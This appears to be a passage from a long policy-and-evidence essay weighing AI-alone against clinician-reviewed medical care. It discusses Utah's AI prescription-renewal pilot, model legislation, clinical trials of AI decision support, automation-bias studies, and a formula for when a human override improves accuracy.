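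Cicero defends the deadline by arguing that delay also harms people, especially those who can't see a doctor. That is true, and a good regulator would answer applications. But a legislature could deal with slow officials by funding more of them, or by letting the company sue the state, without putting an unreviewed AI in charge of patients.

The bill also makes limits harder to add than to remove. Officials would need six votes from a nine-member advisory board to adopt a general rule that materially restricts what licensed AIs do. Four members are clinicians and one represents the public. Even if all five wanted a restriction, they would need one of the other four, who come from fields such as health technology, AI, ethics and patient safety. Officials would also have to produce substantial evidence of a safety risk and show that no milder rule would be enough. They could still suspend a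 single company without the board's vote.

Some of the bill's limits would also be weaker in the places where companies most want to work. A provider can exceed the limits on location and patient numbers for anyone who consents and has a doctor's referral or attestation that they qualify, for example because they live in an area with an official shortage of health professionals. According to Doctronic's own proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. In a state like that, the exception could cover a large share of the population.

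In October 2026, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AMA set out a position accepting that an AI can earn clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it through performance. The AMA uses the word "licensure", but defines it in a footnote as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA would therefore license a function, such as renewing statins, while Cicero would license a company as a provider.

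This is a larger concession than it looks, because the AMA had earlier insisted on keeping physicians in the loop. Under its definition, a state could presumably authorise an AI to renew statins alone. The definition also fits delegation within limits better than Cicero's does, because evidence that an AI renews statins safely doesn't show that the company behind it can treat depression. Cicero's bill does tie each licence to what the AI has shown it can do, so the two might differ less in practice than in name.

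### What the law now requires

American law has no single rule about human oversight of medical AI. Texas is among the strictest states. Since September 2025, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*, practitioners there have had to personally review all AI-generated recommendations before making a clinical decision. That rules out A3 for any use of AI by Texas doctors. Utah is testing how to reach A3 safely.

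The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a device. Bressman and colleagues write that it has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Some already work without a doctor. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes the autonomous eye exam for people with diabetes as a pioneering precedent for regulating medical AI, assigning liability for it and paying for it. So device law doesn't forbid AI from providing care alone, but it suits single-purpose programs much better than general models that can do hundreds of things. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

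The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not require a person to approve each case. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. A hospital could probably meet this duty at A3 if its staff could watch the system and intervene. The duty was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

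### How good is good enough?

Anyone who supports limited delegation needs a standard for the AI to meet, and "as good as a prudent clinician" is an obvious choice. Courts use a similar test to judge whether a doctor was careless. But this standard describes how a careful doctor behaves and doesn't set an error rate, so someone still has to decide which doctors to measure and how many mistakes to allow.

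Doctors working alone are also sometimes the wrong comparison. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors alone seriously harm 50 patients in 1,000 and hybrid care harms 40. An AI that harmed 45 would be licensed for beating the doctors, but switching to it from hybrid care would harm five more patients in every 1,000. For people nearby who can't get an appointment, the same standard is too strict, because it would rule out an AI that is worse than a doctor but much better than no treatment.

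A better standard is the care that the patient would otherwise get. The same AI could then qualify in a rural clinic and fail in a teaching hospital. Many people will find this unfair, since poorer and more remote patients would get a machine that had failed the standard for richer ones, and governments might feel less pressure to send them doctors. The first complaint is weak if these patients would otherwise get no care, but the second is serious. An expiring licence also helps here, because the state can raise the standard when a place gets more doctors.

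Small trials also make it hard to tell whether an AI has met any standard. Suppose Utah's doctors found no serious errors among the first 250 patients. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. That might be acceptable if doctors make as many, but a trial of 250 patients is too small to justify giving the AI much freedom.

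Utah's agreement requires the company to report certain rates in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the AI must reach before doctors stop approving renewals in advance. Officials can therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. The agreement also incorporates Doctronic's proposal, so the company wrote the first draft of its own safety rules. Experts made the state tighten that draft, but Bressman told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards and not leave the terms to developers. Bergman would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, with educators, hospital accreditors and specialty boards helping to set the standard. Developers' fees would pay for it, as they do for part of the FDA's work, so the office would get some of its income from the companies it judged.

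### Limits under commercial pressure

Companies have a reason to push against limits, because each new task brings in more patients. In its proposal, Doctronic calls refills an "ideal starting point" and anticipates managing chronic conditions. Its co-founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injectable drugs, including those for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. Doctors had judged many of the system's refusals too cautious, and the co-founders said they could "tune the system" to approve more requests. In a memo promoting its bill, the Cicero Institute (2026) tells investors and startups that the bill would open "vast 'white spaces'" for AI that works with little supervision.

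People who favour delegation within limits want the AI's authority to grow as evidence comes in, so wanting to expand it isn't a fault. The worry is that it will grow without evidence, or never shrink. A company that loosens the limits on its AI after doctors call it too cautious should be just as ready to tighten them when doctors want more information, and only someone outside the company can check whether it is.

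Utah's limits have held so far. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, and the only change the state had publicly proposed to the drug list was a removal. Mesko describes a smaller programme in the state, in which an AI for acne can choose only from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments and may not prescribe pills.

But Utah's limits haven't faced much pressure yet, because few people depend on the programme. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doing so would be much harder if 100,000 people relied on the AI for their heart drugs and their clinics had cut the staff who used to handle refills.

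## Does better AI performance lead to better outcomes for patients?

The patients in the hypothetical hospital know that AI-alone care will seriously harm fewer of them. Few real hospitals could tell their patients this, because most research on medical AI measures how well a system performs a task, such as diagnosis, and much less of it measures whether patients get better.

### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

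Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, see most of the patients and often have no specialist to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 103 of these officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the officers a program called AI Consult, while the other 51 worked without it.

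AI Consult sends a clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, during the visit. A green signal means the model has found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a serious one. Officers may ignore any signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer thought he had a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

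When Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The main outcome, however, was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back still ill, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

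After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI in the raw figures but less often after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic treated 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another treated 90 with and 585 without. Suppose that treatment fails for 1% of patients at a good clinic and 3% at a bad one, and that AI cuts both rates by a fifth. If three-quarters of the AI patients attend the bad clinic but only a quarter of the others do, the overall failure rate is 2.0% with AI and 1.5% without it, even though AI helped at both clinics. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better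 guide, but Michigan Public reported it as a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning the raw rate.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer than treatment failure (14 patients with AI and 17 without), and the researchers estimate that a trial measuring them would need more than 100,000 patients.

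A benefit too small for this trial to detect could still be worth having. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, preventing one failure would cost about $8 in computing.

The AI may have improved the notes more than the care, because clinical officers could copy its suggestions into the record, and the reviewers judged the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or in how many people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. But these comparisons involved small numbers, and spending on antibiotics fell slightly.

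The trial tested hybrid care at level A1, using a model that newer ones now outperform. The reviewers considered about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of them. No patient received AI-alone care, so the trial can't show whether the humans were to blame for the disappointing result, as someone who favours AI-alone care could argue.

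### Fewer errors, similar recoveries

An earlier study at the same clinics had more promising results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers, some of whom had AI Consult and some of whom did not. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI. In the main part of the study, the doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

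Korom and colleagues calculated that the AI prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits and one diagnostic error in about every 18. Together with the percentages, this gives approximate error rates for each group, which look very different from what patients reported about a week later:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% |
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
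| Patients not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one patient in 25 said they weren't feeling better. Many people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so an AI can correct a lot of errors in their treatment without greatly increasing the number who get well.

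Patients' reports are an imperfect measure too. About 60% of the patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some patients want an antibiotic and feel well treated when they get one. An AI that stopped unnecessary prescriptions might make patients less satisfied while giving them better care.

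OpenAI funded this study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and employed several of the authors. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Still, the ratings were blind, and the later trial, which the Gates Foundation funded, also found better records. The two studies' results are more similar than their headlines suggest, since neither found a clear improvement in patients' health.

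The benefit also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, and many officers left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how they compared with colleagues, and the reduction rose to 13%. A hospital that bought the same software without providing this coaching and feedback might benefit much less.

### Taking a patient's history

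Two large experiments are relevant to Wachter's doubt about whether AI can get the facts it needs from patients, but their results seem to contradict each other.

Google built a system called AMIE to interview patients by text. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested it with trained actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had one conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

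Tu and colleagues then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It diagnosed about as well from these as from transcripts of its own conversations, and better than the doctors had. So AMIE seems to have been better than the doctors at interpreting what patients said, but no better at getting information from them.

The setting probably favoured AMIE. Doctors rarely hold a live consultation by typing, and they couldn't hear or see the patient. AMIE also wrote longer answers, which may have seemed more caring. Only a few scenarios had no new disease to find, although ruling disease out is much of a primary care doctor's work. Unlike real patients, the actors had also learned a script containing the symptoms that matter.

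In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults with no medical training what might be wrong, and where to seek help, in scenarios such as a sudden, severe headache. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without chatbots. The chatbot users were also no better than the other group at choosing between options such as staying at home and calling an ambulance.

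People lost the benefit at two points. Many left out important facts, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who didn't give the severity, location or frequency of gallstone pain. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion, which is understandable, since only 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct.

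Doctors wrote the scenarios and included the relevant facts, so the 94.9% figure doesn't show that the chatbots could take a patient's history. But the study is also a poor guide to AI-alone care, because the participants were acting out someone else's illness and the chatbots dated from 2024 and mostly waited for people to volunteer information. Bean told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. According to OpenAI, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask one as the earlier version. The second problem would also change, because an AI that acted on its own diagnosis wouldn't need the patient to pick the right suggestion, though nobody would be there to reject a wrong one.

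The two experiments' results are compatible because AMIE led the conversation and gave its own diagnosis, while participants in the Oxford study had to lead the conversation and draw the conclusion themselves. An AI that interviews patients well might help people whom a passive chatbot does not.

Some evidence now comes from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 people up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety. Eight weeks later, the final diagnosis in the patient's record was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the doctors', but found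 the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

These results weaken the claim that AMIE works only with actors. But the doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced both their own diagnosis and the "final" one in the record. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and people without a computer. The study also had no comparison group of patients who skipped the interview, and the clinic didn't use AMIE's treatment plans, so the results can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

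### From a better diagnosis to a healthier patient

Ranji's warning about process measures is based on hospitals' efforts to improve quality. Hospitals look for processes associated with good outcomes, measure them and try to improve them. Some of these processes make patients healthier, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. Quality measures also often miss things patients care about, such as trust and unintended harm.

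A better diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, the patient takes the new treatment, and the treatment works. Suppose a better diagnosis changes the treatment half the time, half of those patients take the new treatment, and it prevents serious harm in one in five of those who take it. Then only one better diagnosis in 20 prevents serious harm. An AI would have to improve 200 out of 1,000 diagnoses to spare the ten extra patients in the hypothetical hospital.

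Sometimes patients' measurements improve but their outcomes get worse. The ACCORD trial, reported in 2008, enrolled more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Half received intensive treatment to bring their blood glucose close to normal, and their glucose fell further than that of the other half, who had ordinary targets. But 257 people in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the other group, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early. An AI that was better than any doctor at reaching the lower target could have caused more deaths.

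Ranji uses the Kenyan trial against the JAMA essay by Emanuel and his co-authors. The trial is weak evidence against their main claim, because that claim is about AI working alone. But Ranji's general point still holds, because they need evidence that better performance on their five tasks predicts better outcomes for patients.

### What researchers grade medical AI on

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that both the training and testing of medical AI neglect the results of treatment. Young doctors spend years watching what happens to their patients, whereas language models learn about treatment mostly from publications and guidelines. Researchers then test the models against guidelines or doctors' opinions.

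Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Only 789 dealt with treatment, even nominally, and about 89% of those used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. They found just 16 reusable tests that focused on treatment and used what had happened to real patients. This suggests that developers have little to aim at except agreement with experts, though studies that can't serve as reusable tests may also have measured outcomes.

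Critics give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of one of her drugs, and she was taking a second drug, furosemide, to treat it. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors that draws on guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Her doctor recognised the side effect, replaced the first drug, cut the furosemide and treated her successfully. The case shows that an answer can follow the guidelines for heart failure and still be wrong for the patient, but it is a single case that critics picked to make a point, so it can't show how often AI makes this mistake.

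Treating doctors' judgements as correct also makes it hard to prove that an AI is better than doctors. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, relies on doctors' judgements of AI answers. The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which the company checked by measuring how well it agreed with doctors. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors had each judged whether an answer was factually correct. Even if all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. Measuring agreement can't show whether GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the doctors when it disagreed with them.

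Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. That would be an improvement, but it would still measure performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients. A model could correctly predict which drug works best on average and still recommend pills for a patient who can't swallow them. Kaul and Khurshid accept that trials have flaws and that most medical records aren't ready for large-scale training, so they expect the change to take years.

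### Trials in which software takes over

The evidence is better where software does one narrow job and researchers can measure the result. Insulin dosing is the clearest example. In a 2019 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to an automatic system or to a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. The automatic system adjusted insulin throughout the day, although users still entered their meals. Over six months, the share of time its users spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjusting for where each group started, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day.

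This is good evidence for letting software set these doses. In type 1 diabetes, glucose is much more firmly linked to patients' health than a doctor's rating of a written note is. But six months is too short to measure long-term complications, and the ACCORD deaths are a reason not to assume that lower glucose is always better, particularly in type 2 diabetes. For the type 2 patients in the trial by Nayak and colleagues, the target the clinician chose may matter as much as how quickly the software reached it.

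Breast screening comes closer to replacing a human judgement. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, who could see what the AI had marked. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than standard reading.

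Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Kaul and Khurshid point out that randomised trials found screening for breast and prostate cancer less worthwhile than expected, and that screening can do harm when it finds disease that doesn't need treatment. If the extra cancers found with AI were mostly harmless, more women would have unnecessary surgery. The MASAI researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening has missed. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that removing a human reading hadn't made screening meaningfully worse on this measure. It remains unknown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

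A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing only the second reader. Neither MASAI nor the insulin trial provides much evidence about an AI that treats a patient with depression and failing kidneys. An insulin system gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can correct its mistakes before they do much damage. It may take months for a general medical AI to receive evidence that a drug has failed, and it may never be told that the patient stopped taking the drug.

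Researchers could test AI-alone care directly, and the trial might not have to be enormous. The Kenyan researchers would need a huge number of patients because few of theirs came to serious harm. In the hypothetical hospital, where the rate of serious harm is 4% under hybrid care and 3% under AI-alone care, a trial would need only about 10,600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is slightly more than Agweyu and colleagues enrolled in three months.

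## Does a human check improve AI decisions or spoil them?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best way to judge a human check is to count the decisions that reviewers improve and the ones they spoil. Emanuel and his co-authors think reviewers will do more harm than good as AI improves. Whether they are right depends mainly on three numbers.

### When an override helps

Let a be the probability that the AI's decision is right. Let c be the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, a decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

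accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy is simply a. So review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means that

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right, and it rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | c/f must exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 97% | 32 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

In the hypothetical hospital, the AI alone harms 30 patients in 1,000, so a is 0.97. Suppose the reviewers catch 9 of the 30 errors (c = 0.30) and spoil 19 of the 970 right decisions (f = 0.02). The number of patients harmed under hybrid care is then 30 − 9 + 19 = 40.

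These reviewers seem careful. They leave 98% of the right decisions alone, and they are about 15 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. But the AI makes 32 right decisions for every wrong one, so they have far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. If they correct nine errors, overturning more than nine right decisions would leave more errors than there were before the review.

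Reviewers can still help an AI that is better than they are. The hospital's doctors are right 95% of the time when they decide alone. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's and they always substituted their own judgement, c/f would be 0.95/0.05, or 19, and they would harm 50 patients, as they do alone. But if they overrode the AI only when they were very sure, and so corrected six errors and spoiled two right decisions, 26 patients would be harmed, fewer than under any of the hospital's three arrangements. The JAMA essay's third step, that a better AI gains nothing from a doctor's help, would then be false.

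### Errors that kill

So far every wrong decision has counted equally. Suppose instead that three of the AI's 30 errors would be fatal, such as prescribing a drug to a patient who is severely allergic to it, and that the hospital considers a death as bad as ten serious injuries. Suppose also that the nine errors the reviewers catch include all three fatal ones.

| | Deaths | Serious injuries | Total, counting a death as ten |
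|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone care | 3 | 27 | 57 |
| Hybrid care | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Hybrid care is now better, although it harms ten more people. Human review catches nine errors and adds 19, so it helps if the errors it catches are on average more than 2.1 times as bad as those it adds.

But doctors can also make fatal mistakes. If two of the 19 decisions they spoil lead to deaths, hybrid care's total rises to 58 and AI-alone care is again slightly better. Defending review on these grounds requires evidence that doctors are especially good at catching the worst errors and rarely introduce equally bad ones.

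### Rejecting good advice

In the best-known comparison from real visits, doctors seem to have made an AI's decisions worse. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. An AI questioned each patient by chat for about five minutes, then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor saw the patient by video and made the final decision. Other doctors later judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions in 67.1%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' decisions.

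The detailed ratings allow a rough calculation of c/f. When the AI's recommendation was optimal, the doctor's decision was less than optimal in about 24% of visits. When the AI's recommendation wasn't optimal, the doctor's decision was optimal in about 38% of visits. That makes c/f about 1.6, well below the 3.4 needed at this level of AI accuracy.

But the doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and Zeltzer and colleagues had no record of who did. The study therefore compares the AI with doctors who may have been working alone rather than overriding its advice. It is decent evidence that the AI gave better recommendations for these complaints, but weak evidence about what happens when doctors check them.

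The ratings also don't suggest that doctors were especially good at avoiding the worst errors. In about 13 visits the doctor's decision was potentially harmful and the AI's wasn't, while the reverse was true in about four. Those numbers are small, and the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees did the ratings. The study didn't track whether patients recovered.

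In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made sure that participants saw the advice. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants who used it were right 81% of the time. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's right answers, depending on how often they caught its one wrong answer.

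Experienced cardiologists with a patient in front of them would probably do better. The participants had little information besides the recordings, and more than a third of them were students. Still, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes the same problem more widely, noting in its account of the human-in-the-loop debate that doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

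### Accepting bad advice

Reviewers also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor received six written cases and could choose to consult an AI. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half the doctors could get sound advice on every case, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the six.

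*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a test result that the doctors had never received. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

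Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had found a similar effect in the United States in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard AI that explained its predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

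People may not notice when advice has misled them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which misleading advice contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

Some apparent automation bias is coincidence, though. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations, but doctors who couldn't see it also did so in 19 of 47. Some cases mislead both people and machines, which is another reason a second reader catches fewer errors than one might hope.

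Automation bias is a good reason not to rely on doctors as a safety net, but it can't make hybrid care worse than AI-alone care. When a doctor approves a wrong order, the patient gets the same treatment the AI alone would have given. Only wrong overrides can make the results worse. If the hospital's doctors approved everything without reading it, hybrid care would harm 30 patients instead of 40.

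For the same reason, telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI can backfire. Suppose a warning makes the hospital's reviewers twice as likely to reject any decision, right or wrong. They would then correct 18 errors and spoil 38 right decisions, and the number of patients harmed would rise to 50. Training has to help doctors tell good advice from bad, which is much harder than making them sceptical.

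### AI alone against doctors with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that the combination was "statistically significantly worse", though many people would have expected it to do quite a bit better.

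Human-AI combinations tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision. They did better where people outperformed the AI, as the formula predicts, because a less accurate AI gives reviewers more errors to correct and fewer right decisions to spoil. But these experiments covered many kinds of work besides medicine, so their average can't show that a particular hospital's reviewers do harm. Almost all of them also predate the language models that doctors now use.

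In an early medical test with a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about written cases than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. Parsons and Rodman, who now defend the clinician's judgement, were co-authors. In 2026 the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI published *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, which points out that many participants in studies of this kind had never used such a system. Inexperience may therefore explain some of their lost accuracy, and practice could correct that.

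The study by Cusacovich and colleagues, published in September 2026, is more favourable to hybrid care. Thirteen doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and their list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases.

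Doctors with the AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the result is too imprecise to show whether the doctors helped or harmed. Their odds of naming the right diagnosis could plausibly have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high. The AI also ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Doctors who neither help nor harm a model of that quality would probably harm a more accurate one, unless they also became better at knowing when to override it.

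Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the AI raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated. The researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without AI had done badly on it in the same study, so some cases looked hard only because those doctors were unlucky. In cases that all the doctors without AI got right, the AI group could only match them or do worse.

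### What a doctor should do when the AI disagrees

A doctor who disagrees with an AI doesn't know which of them is wrong. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three rules that other writers and guidelines have proposed: the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second doctor.

They test the rules on an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding arrives at hospital short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which could cause serious bleeding. The patient is stable and worried about bleeding, so the doctor would rather give no drug and watch closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which option is better.

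Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general rules. Deferring to the AI may mean ignoring what the patient has just told the doctor. Guidelines that let doctors overrule an AI "when necessary" don't specify when it is necessary. A second opinion takes time, which matters if the clot needs prompt treatment, and the second doctor may propose yet another treatment. Asking for one only after a disagreement also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree and are both wrong. In the hypothetical hospital, 21 of the 40 patients harmed under hybrid care had a doctor who failed to correct the AI's mistake, and in many of those cases the doctor may not have disagreed with the AI.

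When a doctor and an AI disagree, Pozzi and colleagues want the doctor to work out why. The doctor may have evidence that the AI lacks, may weigh the same risks differently, or may be prioritizing something else the patient values. The doctor might then reconsider, repeat a test or choose a treatment in between, such as a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues don't want a standard protocol for this, because disagreements have too many sources.

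Distinguishing the sources of disagreement is useful, but without a protocol it gives a busy doctor little more guidance than "overrule it when necessary". A compromise may not be safe either, since a short course of treatment could expose the patient to a risk of bleeding without dealing with the clot. Pozzi and colleagues also assume that their AI performs about as well as doctors. If it performs better, a difference of opinion about the same evidence is a much weaker reason to override it.

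The hospital could turn their distinction into a rule. Suppose its reviewers' 28 consequential overrides divide like this:

| Reason for the override | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor had information that the AI lacked | 8 | 2 |
| The doctor judged the same information differently | 1 | 17 |

If the hospital let doctors override the AI only on the basis of new information, it would harm 24 patients instead of 40. When the disagreement was about values, the doctor would ask the patient. Zeltzer and colleagues found some support for such a rule. Doctors sometimes did better than the AI because, among other reasons, the patient's story had changed since the chat or the doctor could see something on video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

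Doctors would need to know what information the AI had used. A doctor who isn't sure whether it has already accounted for a patient's history of bleeding may count that history twice. Doctors would also need to be free to act on what they know. In *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020) ask when clinicians can really decide against a system that everyone expects to be right. Fear of being sued could make that harder.

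### Designing a better check

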